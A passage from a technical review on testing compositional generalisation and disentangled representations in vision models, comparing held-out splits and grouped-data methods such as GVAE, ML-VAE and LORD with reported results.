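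Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a code must look like if readouts trained on some combinations are to work on all of them. They proved a result for factors with two values each and linear readouts trained in the standard way. Suppose that every permitted choice of training combinations gives a readout that is correct on the full grid, and that these readouts all assign the same probabilities. Then the code for an image with factor values c₁, …, c_k must be a sum with one vector for each value:

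z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

Changing one factor must also move the code at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other factor. In the same setting, this structure is sufficient for generalisation as well as necessary. The result does not require the directions to coincide with single units.

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely the codes of real models match a sum of vectors, one for each factor value. They estimated each vector by averaging the codes of all images with that factor value, then computed how much of the variation in the codes the sums explain. Across CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO networks on three datasets, the sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. When they trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations of factor values and tested them on unseen combinations, networks with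 a higher percentage were more accurate. The trend held for a wide range of training fractions.

This could explain why the scores of single units fail to predict reuse while measures based on directions succeed. It can't explain all of Xu and colleagues' results, because a linear readout would undo a rotation of the code, and theirs still did poorly at the bottleneck. The theory also treats the encoder as fixed, and the experiments used encoders already trained on very large image collections, which may have included the combinations held out from the readout's training.

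## Testing new combinations and new values of familiar factors

Researchers who train a model from scratch know which data it was trained on. Datasets such as dSprites and 3D Shapes contain an image for every combination of factor values, so researchers can hold out any combination. The same model can pass the test easily or fail it completely, depending on which combinations they hold out.

### Choosing what to hold out

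Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) distinguished three kinds of held-out set in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. In recombination-to-element, the training set lacks a small block of combinations defined by restricting every factor, such as large ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner. In recombination-to-range, it lacks a combination of only some factors, whatever values the others take, such as blue spheres of any size in front of any wall. In extrapolation, it lacks a whole range of values of one factor, such as every position in the right half of the image. The first two kinds test new combinations, while extrapolation tests new values, so a model can't solve it by recombining familiar ones.

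The three splits that Montero and colleagues used on 3D Shapes differ enormously in size:

| Split | What the training set lacks | Images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | Cylinders of one size, seen from one angle, with floor, wall and object all in the upper half of the hue scale | At most 125 |
| Recombination-to-range | Oblong objects in the upper half of the hue scale | 60,000 |
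| Extrapolation | Floors in the upper half of the hue scale | 240,000 |

The split in the middle row removes every 3D Shapes image of an oblong with an object hue from cyan upwards. The dataset has 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images. A quarter of them, 120,000, show the oblong, and half of those have one of the five affected object hues. The split therefore removes 60,000 images, or 12.5% of the dataset, and leaves 420,000 for training. Every individual value is still common in the training set, which has 60,000 oblongs in the other five hues and 36,000 objects of other shapes in each affected hue.

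The tester must also exclude the 60,000 images from the unlabelled stage. A drop in accuracy could also come from having fewer training images, so the tester should train a second model with a random 60,000 removed. Because every held-out image shows an oblong, a readout that labelled any unusual-looking image "oblong" would score 100% on shape. The tester should therefore also hold out some images of other shapes in the same five hues and check that the readout classifies them correctly.

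### Why a mild split is easy to pass

For each of the 125 or so cylinders in the first row of the table, the training set contains the same cylinder in the same room, one size smaller or seen from the next angle. A model that stored its training images and blended the closest ones would draw the missing cylinder almost correctly, without representing any factor separately. Success on this split is therefore weak evidence that a model can recombine factors.

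Blending works less well on the oblongs, because the training set has no magenta oblong of any size or from any angle. The nearest images show either an oblong in the wrong colour or a magenta object of the wrong shape. Some of the 60,000 images are still easier than others. Montero and colleagues noticed that their models occasionally drew a held-out oblong correctly, mostly when it was cyan, which is close to the green that the models had seen on oblongs. The models did worse on magenta. A single average over the held-out set hides this difference, so it's worth reporting results for each hue.

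SCAN's success with unseen descriptions may have the same explanation. Montero and colleagues suspected that SCAN's test resembled recombination-to-element. The DeepMind team removed only a small share of the combinations, which is consistent with that suspicion.

If a factor has a natural order, the position of the gap also matters. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* points out that a model that can interpolate but not extrapolate will do better on a gap in the middle of the range than on one at the end. Size and position test extrapolation more cleanly than hue does, because hue is circular. The hues beyond magenta lead back to red, so removing the upper half of the hue scale leaves a gap with familiar colours on both sides.

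### VAEs asked to draw the missing combinations

Montero and colleagues trained six kinds of model on each split: an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β = 8 and β = 12, and FactorVAEs with three strengths of penalty on statistical dependence between units. Each model had ten units and learned, without labels, to reproduce its training images. The researchers then examined how it reconstructed held-out images. They trained each model three times, measured disentanglement with DCI and reported the most disentangled run.

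None of these models became perfectly disentangled, so a failure might have meant only that the codes weren't good enough. Montero and colleagues therefore added a seventh model, a decoder with no encoder, which they trained to generate images using the true factor values as its code. If disentanglement were enough, this decoder should have had no trouble with new combinations.

On dSprites, the researchers divided the range of each of the five factors into three bins, which gives 3⁵ = 243 blocks of combinations. For the recombination-to-element split, they removed one block, which contained ellipses in the bottom right corner. For the main recombination-to-range split, they removed every square in the right half of the image, or a sixth of the dataset. The training data still included many squares on the left and many ellipses and hearts on the right. For extrapolation, they removed every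 object beyond a certain horizontal position and tried four cut-offs.

All the models passed recombination-to-element, whatever their disentanglement score. The entangled ones tended to draw slightly better pictures, because a high β blurred fine detail. With β = 12, the model often drew a small ellipse as a circle. All the models failed the other two splits, and more disentangled models did no better than entangled ones. In the extrapolation test, the models tended to draw the object near the middle of the image, at the position in the training data closest to its true one.

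When required to draw a square on the right, both entangled and disentangled models got the position right but the shape wrong. The entangled models tended to draw a blob, which keeps the average pixel error low when a model can't predict the shape. The more disentangled models drew a sharp, recognisable shape. Of the shapes familiar from that part of the image, it was the one with pixels most similar to the square's.

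The decoder that received the true factors also failed. Its average error on the held-out images was lower than that of the other models, but when Montero and colleagues looked at its pictures, they did not show the combination left out of training. A model can therefore have a low average error and still fail completely to produce the new combination, which is what the test is about. Testers need to score the shape separately or look at the pictures.

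The results on 3D Shapes followed the same pattern. The models reconstructed the held-out cylinders, but they usually replaced the held-out oblongs with a combination of colour and shape from the training set. None could extrapolate to new floor colours.

Besides removing squares on the right from the dSprites training set, Montero and colleagues tried removing large squares and squares rotated by more than 90 degrees, and they report very similar results for all three. The rotation result is somewhat suspicious, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so almost every held-out square has a near-identical image in the training set. It's hard to see why a model would fail on those. Held-out images should look new, as well as having new labels.

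### A task that requires recombination

Reproducing an image doesn't require a model to recombine factors, so training on that task may not have taught the VAEs to do so. Montero and colleagues tested this possibility with a second task on dSprites. The model received two images and an instruction naming one factor. It had to redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second, for instance by changing a heart to a square while keeping its position and size.

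The encoder processed both images, and a linear layer combined the two codes with the instruction before the decoder generated the resulting image. The model became highly disentangled as it learned the task, even with β = 1. With a higher β, it couldn't learn the task. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, which are high when the decoder gives a low probability to the correct image.

| Split | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on held-out images |
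|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

Training the model to recombine factors made its codes more disentangled, but the model still failed the two harder splits and confused shapes in the same way as the disentangled VAEs.

Montero and colleagues concluded that all their models generalised by overall similarity to the training images. They suggested that disentanglement may be necessary for recombination but not sufficient, and that a model may also need a mechanism for binding the factors together. They also raised the possibility that richer training data could make disentangled codes unnecessary. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. In most cases they tested the encoder and decoder together, so they couldn't tell how often the encoder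 had produced a good code for a new image, a question the group returned to in 2022.

### Reading the factors from new images

Schott and colleagues tested how well models predict the factor values of an image, rather than how well they generate images. Prediction depends only on the encoder and the readout. They compared 17 approaches and trained more than 2,000 models, which took about 20,000 GPU hours.

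Only one of the 17 approaches, the β-VAE, was fully unsupervised. Three others (Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL) learned from pairs of images that differed in only some of their factors. For all four, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small neural network to predict the factors from its representation. Ten more were networks trained directly on the factor labels, including ordinary convolutional networks and designs with built-in rotation symmetry. The last three were pretrained on ImageNet.

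Each approach was tested on four splits, with about 30% of the images for training and 70% for testing. The random split was a baseline. The composition split held out some combinations of factor values from training. The interpolation split removed values from the training set at regular intervals, such as the third and eighth of ten floor colours, and the extrapolation split removed values at the top of the range.

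The score for factor j was

R²_j = 1 − MSE_j / σ_j²

MSE_j is the average squared error of the predictions, and σ_j² is the variance of the factor over the whole dataset. A perfect model scores 1, a model whose average squared error equals the factor's variance scores 0, and a model with a larger error gets a negative score. The table shows five of the 17 approaches on two datasets, with R² multiplied by 100.

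| Approach | 3D Shapes: random | 3D Shapes: composition | 3D Shapes: interpolation | 3D Shapes: extrapolation | MPI3D: random | MPI3D: composition | MPI3D: interpolation | MPI3D: extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 99.9 | 99.6 | 90.8 | 34.4 | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| SlowVAE | 99.8 | 97.2 | 87.4 | 32.8 | 89.0 | −16.6 | −10.9 | −31.5 |
| Convolutional network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
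| DenseNet | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 48.5 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 54.6 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 46.1 | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |

On 3D Shapes, nearly every approach handled new combinations and in-between values, but not values outside the training range. On the photographs of MPI3D, performance dropped sharply for all three kinds of novelty, even in networks trained on the labels. Schott and colleagues got similar results with computer-generated images of the same scenes, so the realism of the photographs wasn't the cause. They suspected that 3D Shapes is easy because the floor, wall and object always appear in roughly the same places. This lets a network read a colour from a fixed spot, whereas on MPI3D it first has to find the object.

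The composition splits also differed in severity. On 3D Shapes, the training set included every image in which the floor, wall or object had the first of its ten colours, or the camera had the first of its 15 angles. The test set contained all other images. Any three of these four values in a test image had therefore occurred together in training, and only the full set of four was new. On MPI3D, the split involved only the robot arm's two axes of movement, so each test image contained a new pair of values. The near-perfect composition scores on 3D Shapes therefore came from a much milder test than the low scores on MPI3D. This difference can't fully explain the gap, because interpolation scores also fell sharply on MPI3D.

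### Which factor goes wrong, and in which direction

To find the source of the errors, Schott and colleagues looked at test images in which only one factor had a new value. For example, they tested a model trained on small and medium hearts with a large heart at a familiar position. The models got the size wrong but predicted the position almost as well as on a random split, although the results varied more. An unfamiliar value in one factor did not usually prevent the models from predicting the others.

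The errors on the new values had a consistent direction. Schott and colleagues measured it with the ratio

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

Suppose that the training images have horizontal positions from 0 to 24, with a mean of 12, and the object in a test image is at position 30. A model that answers 21 has r = 9/18 = 0.5. For the networks trained on labels, with or without ImageNet, r was mostly between 0 and 1, which means that they placed the new value closer to the training mean than it really was. (Schott and colleagues left the other four approaches out of this analysis because they performed worse.)

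The ratio r alone doesn't show how badly the predictions fail. A model that always predicted 24, the highest position in its training data, would have r = 0.67. But on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, the predictions for new values also correlated negatively with the true values, at −0.48 or lower, so they didn't merely stop at the edge of the familiar range. Different models made similar errors, with correlations of at least 0.57 between their predictions, so averaging several models would do little to correct the error.

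Schott and colleagues also compared DCI with accuracy for the β-VAE and the three approaches that learned from pairs. The correlation was 0.63 (0.67 when they compared ranks), which they described as weak but positive. Taken at face value, disentanglement would account for about 40% of the variation in accuracy. But the correlation varied between datasets and splits, and it wasn't statistically significant for composition on 3D Shapes. The image pairs also gave three of the four approaches extra information, which may have improved both disentanglement and accuracy. All four generally did worse on the new images than the networks trained on labels. Montero and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between disentanglement and generalisation when they looked at their models' drawings.

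The readout wasn't the obstacle. When Schott and colleagues trained it on the true factor values instead of a learned code, it scored at least 0.996 on every split, even when they flipped the values' signs. A readout can evidently extrapolate from a correct code, at least when each unit equals a factor or its negative. They did not test codes that stretch or bend the scale of a factor.

This benchmark doesn't test new objects. Schott and colleagues didn't split along any factor that lacks a natural order, so every shape in the test images had appeared in training, combined with every value of the other factors that the training set contained. They treated the people in CelebGlow, their dataset of artificially altered celebrity faces, the same way. The benchmark therefore also leaves out combinations like the square on the right, where Montero and colleagues' models failed. Testing new objects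 requires splits that keep whole classes out of training.

### A more favourable result with correlated factors

In real data, combinations are more often rare than completely absent. Tall people tend to have long feet, but a few tall people have short ones. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on data of this kind. They used dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, but made two factors rise and fall together by drawing training images with a probability proportional to

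exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two factors, α puts them on the same scale and σ sets how far they may differ. With a small σ, nearly all the training images lie close to a diagonal line. In one version of 3D Shapes, for instance, large objects mostly appeared at high viewing angles and small ones at low angles.

The models had trouble separating the correlated pair. With σ = 0.2, size and viewing angle scored 0.38 on a measure of how hard two factors are to tell apart, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair and 0.08 for the same two factors without the correlation. Typically, one unit followed the diagonal, along which both factors increase together, and another followed the small deviations from it. Träuble and colleagues proved that training favours this entanglement. The VAE's prior treats the units as independent, so a fully disentangled model would also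 generate many large objects at low angles, which the training data hardly contain. An entangled model can match the data better. Standard disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem because they were averaged over all factors.

Even so, one of these entangled models generalised to new combinations without giving each factor its own unit. Träuble and colleagues gave it large objects at low angles, which had effectively zero probability in training, and it reconstructed them correctly. When they plotted its codes for the training images, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid. The codes for the new combinations extended this grid and fell where expected.

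This test differs from Montero and colleagues' in several ways, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Size and viewing angle both have a natural order, so a new combination can lie further along two familiar directions, whereas no such direction leads from an ellipse to a square. The training data here also thinned out gradually away from the diagonal. With σ = 0.2, a combination halfway across the range from the diagonal is still about 4% as common as one on it, so the model gets some examples of the two factors varying separately. Montero and colleagues' training data contained no squares on the right.

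The evidence is also more limited, because Träuble and colleagues didn't measure how often the models succeeded. They showed six reconstructions and a plot of codes from the model with the highest DCI score out of 180, and similar plots for some other models. The result shows that a VAE can extend its code to unfamiliar combinations of ordered factors, but it doesn't show whether most VAEs do.

The entanglement itself was easy to reduce in this case. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression could replace the two mixed units with estimates of size and angle, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often gave perfect DCI, even though the pairs had the same correlation as the rest of the data.

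### A test with adjustable difficulty

These studies used such different splits that their results are hard to compare. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, published in November 2025 by a team from IBM Research and ETH Zurich, addresses this problem with a scale of difficulty. The team calls the method orthotopic evaluation, after the orthotope, a box with any number of dimensions.

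The tester first picks a threshold for each factor and marks the values at or above it. A number c then determines the split. An image goes into the training set if at most c of its factors have marked values, and into the test set otherwise. With c = 0, the training set has no marked values, so the test requires extrapolation. With c = 1, every value occurs in training, but no two marked values occur together. As c rises further, the training set gains images with two marked values, then three, and so on. When c is one less than the number of factors, the training set lacks only the images in which every value is marked. When c equals the number of factors, the training set lacks nothing and the test is an ordinary one.

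For c = 1 on 3D Shapes, the team marked the last three hues of the floor, wall and object, the last two sizes and one of the four shapes, and left the viewing angle free. The training set combines the 92,610 images with no marked value and the 180,810 with exactly one, for a total of 273,420 images, or 57% of the dataset. The team adjusted the thresholds for each value of c to keep the training set near 60%, so that a harder split did not also mean less data.

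The combined test covers every pair of factors in one training run. Montero and colleagues and Mahon and colleagues tested a few pairs separately, but testing every pair that way would take ten runs for five factors. Scores on the combined test were 11.6% lower on average, which is unsurprising because it removes about 40% of the data instead of 10% and tests more factors. Largely the same kinds of model did best under both methods.

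The team trained more than 5,000 networks on six datasets, all with factor labels. The networks included older convolutional networks, newer ones such as ConvNeXt, and vision transformers. An answer was correct only if every factor was right. No network could extrapolate on any dataset, but almost all were perfect on the ordinary test. In the tests between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with c. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most networks reached nearly 100% once c was 2 or more but struggled at c = 1. A report of success on new combinations therefore means little unless it includes which values the model had seen together.

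Shape and size were the most difficult pair. When the team held out combinations of these two factors on dSprites, most networks scored 100% on familiar combinations and 0% on new ones. Two ResNets did slightly better on the new ones, at 11% and 18%. The models that Mahon and colleagues tested on this pair had also scored about zero. Pretraining on ImageNet generally made results worse, and training for up to 240 times as long did not help.

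Using a separate network for each factor helped. It raised accuracy on the dSprites pair to 84%, and across the datasets it beat ConvNeXt, the best of the ordinary networks, by 21.38% on average, but it made the model several times larger. The team's smaller alternative, called an attribute invariant network, gives each factor its own copy of only the first layer and shares most of the rest. It raised accuracy by an average of 23.43 percentage points over an ordinary ResNet-18, with 6.4% to 16% more parameters. On MPI3D, the ordinary network scored 42%, the attribute invariant network 54% and the separate networks 71%. Both designs require the factors to be known in advance, so neither directly solves the problem for unsupervised models. The splitting rule, however, works just as well for unlabelled training, provided the tester knows the factors.

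Choosing the best version of a model from its training run is difficult. The team tried picking the version with the highest accuracy on familiar combinations, and also tried picking by accuracy on one extra held-out combination. On average, the first method chose a version 9.26 percentage points below the best one, and the second chose one 9.97 points below, so accuracy on one held-out combination is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on the others.

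The team also found that shape and size were hard to recombine on every dataset where they tested both, whereas an object's size and the colour of the wall behind it were easy. They suspected that the difficulty comes from how the two factors interact to produce the image, since changing an object's size also changes which pixels show its shape.

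## Testing and training for objects and classes never seen

The splits by combination and by range left every shape in the training set. To test for novel content, the tester has to remove whole objects from that set, such as every image of a particular chair. As with the triangle on the grid, there is then no correct content code to compare with the encoder's output. The tester can still check that two views of an unseen chair get nearly the same content code, that two different unseen chairs get different codes, and that the viewpoint is correct for all of them.

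### Holding out whole classes

A class-disjoint split puts all the images of a class into either the training set or the test set. A class usually means one thing, such as one design of chair. A random split would not keep the test classes out of training. Chairs, a dataset of computer-generated images, has 62 views of each design, so holding out a random fifth of the images would leave some views of practically every design in the training set.

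Hosoya used class-disjoint splits on Chairs, Multi-PIE (photographs of faces in 15 views with three expressions) and KTH (video frames of people walking, jogging or running). The last two columns of the table apply to his few-shot test, in which a model must recognise held-out classes from a few examples.

| Dataset | Training set | Held-out set | Classes in the few-shot test | Success rate from guessing |
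|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-PIE | 268 people | 69 people | 378 combinations of person and outfit | 0.26% |
| Chairs | 650 designs | 159 designs | 159 designs | 0.63% |
| KTH | 20 people, 960 clips | 5 people, 240 clips | 240 clips | 0.42% |

The 378 classes for Multi-PIE are hard to reconcile with the rest of Hosoya's description, since 69 people in four outfits would give at most 276 classes.

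Even in a class-disjoint split, the held-out classes can be similar to the training classes. The 159 held-out designs are all chairs, so success with them doesn't show how the encoder would handle a table. Researchers also split the same dataset in different ways, so you can't tell from its name whether the test classes were new. Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, also used KTH, but they trained on all 25 people and held out a tenth of the images, so they tested only on new images of people seen in training.

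### Swapping, few-shot classification and leakage

In the swapping test, the encoder splits each of two images into a content code and a transformation code. The decoder then draws a new image from the content code of one and the transformation code of the other. Given chair A from the front and chair B from the side, it should draw chair A from the side. Researchers usually show many swaps in a grid and judge them by eye.

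A grid of swaps can look right even when the codes are poorly separated. A viewer will notice a wrong pose at once, but may not notice that an unfamiliar face has drifted towards one from the training set. Gabbay and Hoshen therefore measured the result on datasets that contain the correct image, such as Cars3D, which shows 183 car models from 96 viewpoints. They used LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features of a pretrained network, where lower is better. (They use the word "content" for what this article calls the transformation, and "class" for the content.)

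Swapping codes between images can give a low error even when the codes are not disentangled. On Cars3D, Gabbay and Hoshen's best model had an error of 0.078, and a variant with a different training scheme had 0.082. Yet a classifier could identify the car from the variant's transformation code 92% of the time, and the viewpoint from its content code 97% of the time. Each code held most of the information meant for the other, and the decoder presumably did not use the surplus.

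Few-shot classification tests the content code without the decoder. In Hosoya's version, a few example images of each unseen class form the gallery, and the remaining images are probes. The tester assigns each probe to the class of the gallery image whose content code is closest in angle. With one example per chair, the gallery has 159 images and there are 61 × 159 = 9,699 probes. Random guessing would classify about 61 probes correctly, or 1 in 159 (0.63%). More examples per class don't change this rate, because every class still has an equal share of the gallery.

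However, a content code can easily beat chance without distinguishing similar chairs. If it could only tell apart ten broad kinds of chair, with about 16 designs in each, guessing within the right kind would succeed about 6% of the time, which is ten times the chance level. A better baseline is an ordinary VAE with the same architecture, which Hosoya included, or the raw pixels.

Results also depend on how a class is defined. In the KTH test, each clip is a class, and each held-out person appears in 48 clips. A code that perfectly identified only the person would succeed just 1 time in 48, while a code that recorded the background and clothing might do very well.

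One-shot results are the most informative, because extra examples also make the test easier in a way that has little to do with separating content from viewpoint. Chairs shows each chair from 31 horizontal angles at two heights. If the angles go all the way round the chair, each view has five close neighbours: the same angle at the other height, and the next angle on either side at both heights. A single gallery image of the right chair is then one of the probe's neighbours about 8% of the time. With ten gallery images, at least one is a neighbour about 60% of the time, so even a code that depends heavily on viewpoint can produce a correct match.

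Few-shot classification does not use the transformation code, which may still contain the object's identity. To test for this leakage, the tester trains one classifier to identify the object from the transformation code and another to identify the viewpoint from the content code. Ideally, both perform at chance. An empty code also gives chance accuracy, so the tester must check that the transformation code still predicts the viewpoint. A weak classifier may also perform at chance because it misses information that is present in a tangled form.

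It also matters which objects the classifier has to identify. Gabbay and Hoshen held out 20 cars, so chance would be 5% if the classifier had to identify only those, but they report chance on Cars3D as below 1%. That fits a test on all 183 cars or on the 163 training cars, so their leakage result for this dataset apparently doesn't isolate unseen cars. One could isolate them by training the classifier on some images of the held-out cars and testing it on others, with the encoder frozen.

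### How grouped data make room for new things

Grouped data identify which training images show the same thing. The groups don't need names, and two groups may show the same person, as *Adversarial Disentanglement with Grouped Observations* (2020) points out. Videos are an easy source of such groups because the frames of a video usually show the same object.

Hosoya's approach relies on a continuous space of chair shapes, which a model can learn from groups. Training pushes the content codes of different views of one chair towards the same point in that space. The encoder computes this point from the pixels instead of looking it up, so it also produces one for a chair it has never seen. The new chair is not guaranteed to land near chairs that resemble it. Two unseen chairs could even land on the same point, which is why the few-shot test is useful.

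### GVAE and ML-VAE

Hosoya's model, the group-contrastive variational autoencoder (GVAE), assumes that the K images x₁, …, x_K in a group share one content code z, while each image has its own transformation code y_k. All the codes have the VAE's usual prior, and the decoder f generates image k from y_k and z, with added noise.

The probability that the model gives to a group is an average over all possible codes, which is too expensive to compute. As in an ordinary VAE, the encoder proposes likely codes through a distribution q. Dividing by q inside the average and multiplying by it again leaves the value unchanged:

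log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x, y, z) / q(y, z|x) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(x, y, z) − log q(y, z|x) ]

Here x and y stand for all the images and transformation codes in the group. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Both p and q are products of separate factors for z and for each y_k, so the right-hand side splits into the quantity that training maximises:

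L = E_q[ Σ_k log p(x_k|y_k, z) ] − Σ_k KL( q(y_k|x_k) ‖ p(y_k) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of every image in the group from the same z, so the transformation codes have to encode the differences between the images. The other two terms penalise information, as in the β-VAE. This favours keeping the chair's identity in z, because encoding it there incurs the penalty once per group, whereas encoding it in the transformation codes incurs it K times.

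It remains to say how K images produce one content code. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean h_k and a variance s_k for every unit of the content code. GVAE averages both:

mean = (1/K) Σ_k h_k  variance = (1/K) Σ_k s_k

ML-VAE, the multi-level variational autoencoder that Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin published in 2018, has the same objective but multiplies the K bell curves. Multiplying bell curves adds their exponents, which gives −½ Σ_k (z − h_k)²/s_k. Collecting the terms in z² and z shows that this is another bell curve, with

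mean = Σ_k (h_k/s_k) / Σ_k (1/s_k)  variance = 1 / Σ_k (1/s_k)

Suppose a group has two images. The encoder gives the first a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and the second a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.9. GVAE takes the plain averages, which are a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. ML-VAE weights each image by the inverse of its variance, so the weights are 10 and 1.11. The mean is then (10 × 1 + 1.11 × 3)/11.11 = 1.2, and the variance is 1/11.11 = 0.09. The ML-VAE mean is close to that of the image encoded with more certainty, and its variance is lower than either image's.

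ML-VAE's rule is the standard way to combine independent evidence, but it changes what the encoder has to learn. Under GVAE, every view's estimate has equal weight in the group's code, even a poor one, so training pushes the encoder to get the content right from every view. Under ML-VAE, the encoder can give a difficult view a large variance, so that its estimate has little effect on the code. In a one-shot test, each code comes from a single image and the two rules give the same result, so any difference between the models must come from what their encoders learned in training.

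### Hosoya's results on faces, chairs and pedestrians

Hosoya trained both models on random groups of five images, with 100 numbers for the content and only three for the transformation. He found that the transformation code had to be small. When it was larger, it learned to represent everything in the image, including the content, and the content code became useless. The extra penalty for storing identity in the transformation codes was evidently not enough to prevent this. *Adversarial Disentanglement with Grouped Observations* likewise criticises both models for having no explicit mechanism to keep content out of the transformation code.

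In the swapping test on Multi-PIE, GVAE worked about as well for unseen people as for people from the training set. ML-VAE's pictures looked equally good. On KTH, the quality dropped somewhat for unseen people, and the person was not very clear in the pictures even for people from the training set.

Hosoya then trained the same architecture with groups of one image, which makes it an ordinary VAE with a single code. On Multi-PIE, the two parts of the code did not clearly separate content from transformation, and many swapped images were corrupted. The ungrouped models also generally did badly in few-shot classification. Since the architecture was unchanged, the ability to handle new faces and chairs came from the groups.

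The few-shot test showed a difference between GVAE and ML-VAE that the pictures had not. Hosoya trained three models with each method and tested each model on 100 random choices of gallery images. On average, GVAE did better on Multi-PIE and Chairs, while ML-VAE did moderately better on KTH. Results varied widely between runs, especially for ML-VAE on Multi-PIE and Chairs, where its best run matched GVAE. Hosoya concluded that comparing single runs would be meaningless. With only three runs per method, the ranking is uncertain, but the results suggest that ML-VAE was harder to train.

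Some ML-VAE runs failed, with every mean stuck at 0. In others, every variance was stuck at 1, which gave the means equal weights, so ML-VAE took a plain average of them, as GVAE does. The best ML-VAE model on Multi-PIE was one of these equal-weight runs, which is some evidence against ML-VAE's more elaborate rule of weighting the means by their variances.

The content units of another ML-VAE model trained on faces support the worry about difficult views. Many had high certainty for one viewpoint, such as the left profile, and very low certainty for others. Changing such a unit altered the generated face strongly in that view and only slightly in others. GVAE used fewer content units, and they affected all views more evenly. ML-VAE's content code therefore depended partly on viewpoint, which Hosoya suggested as one reason for its weaker few-shot results.

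Viewpoint also affected GVAE, which recognised unseen faces and chairs better from diagonal views than from the front or the side, so an average across views hides some of the failures. Hosoya also tried smaller datasets, most of which gave poor results. *Group-Based Learning of Disentangled Representations with Generalizability for Novel Contents* (Hosoya, 2019) later reported success on five datasets.

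### LORD: learning the codes before the encoder

Gabbay and Hoshen took a different route with LORD (latent optimisation for representation disentanglement), which begins without an encoder. Each class y in the training set has one content code e_y, and each image i has its own transformation code c_i. Both start as random numbers, and training adjusts them directly, along with the decoder G, to minimise

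Σ_i ‖ G(e_{y_i}, c_i + noise) − x_i ‖ + λ‖c_i‖²

All images of a car share the same content code, so the code can't contain information about the viewpoint of a particular image. In GVAE and ML-VAE, by contrast, the content code depends on which few images are in the group, so it can contain some information about their viewpoints.

The noise is there to keep identity out of the transformation code. A VAE also adds noise to its codes, but its encoder controls the amount. In one of Gabbay and Hoshen's models with the usual KL penalty, 126 of the 128 transformation units carried no information, but the other two had large means and very small spreads, so they could still carry a lot of it. LORD fixes the noise at a spread of 1 for every unit, so the code can carry more information only by using larger numbers, which the λ term penalises.

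LORD's first stage learns codes only for the training images. To get codes for a test image, Gabbay and Hoshen first tried fitting new ones to it with the decoder frozen, but this worked badly. The swapping error on Cars3D was 0.175, and a classifier could predict the viewpoint from the content code half the time. A single image doesn't show which features belong to the car and which to the viewpoint. LORD therefore has a second stage, which trains two encoders to predict the learned codes from the training images while the decoder keeps learning to reconstruct those images. The encoders can then produce codes for an image of an unseen class.

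The table compares LORD with ML-VAE and DrNet, a method from 2017 that trains a second network to detect whether identity has leaked. SmallNorb contains photographs of toys, with 25 toys in the training set and 25 in the test set. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, with 9,177 people in the training set and 1,000 in the test set.

| Model | Swapping error: Cars3D | Swapping error: SmallNorb | Swapping error: CelebA | Identity read from transformation code: Cars3D | Identity read from transformation code: SmallNorb | Identity read from transformation code: CelebA |
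|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-VAE | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.222 | 77% | 90% | 17% |
| DrNet | 0.095 | 0.166 | 0.229 | 26% | under 1% | 3% |
| LORD | 0.078 | 0.117 | 0.197 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

LORD's leakage was at chance on all three datasets. In the other direction, a classifier predicted the viewpoint from LORD's content code with 1% accuracy on Cars3D and 5% on SmallNorb, also chance. For ML-VAE, the accuracies were 96% and 93%.

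ML-VAE did far worse here than in Hosoya's experiments, possibly because of the size of its transformation code. Hosoya used three numbers, while Gabbay and Hoshen used 128 for their own model. If they also used 128 for ML-VAE, Hosoya's finding about large transformation codes would predict the leakage. They didn't test GVAE, but one variant of LORD closely resembles it, with encoders from the start, averaged content codes and a KL penalty. That variant's transformation code revealed the car 95% of the time.

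Gabbay and Hoshen also tested a variant that kept the shared content codes but used an encoder for the transformation from the beginning. Its loss was slightly lower than LORD's on both the training and test images, and its swapping error was almost the same (0.079). But a classifier could identify the car from the variant's transformation code 22% of the time, more often than from LORD's. Choosing between the two models by their loss or their swapped pictures would have favoured the variant or, at best, shown no difference.

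LORD needs about twice as many training iterations as the variants with encoders. It also compares images using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Gabbay and Hoshen don't count this as extra supervision because ImageNet has little to do with their datasets, but the network did learn its features from other labelled images.

### What the groups cost

Someone has to decide which images belong together, which is a form of supervision, and Hosoya himself later called the approach weakly supervised. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns models trained only on unlabelled images, without the information that groups add. The success of GVAE and LORD on new faces and cars therefore doesn't support the claim that unsupervised disentanglement generalises to novel content. If anything, the failure of Hosoya's ungrouped VAE counts against that claim, although it was only one kind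 of unsupervised model.

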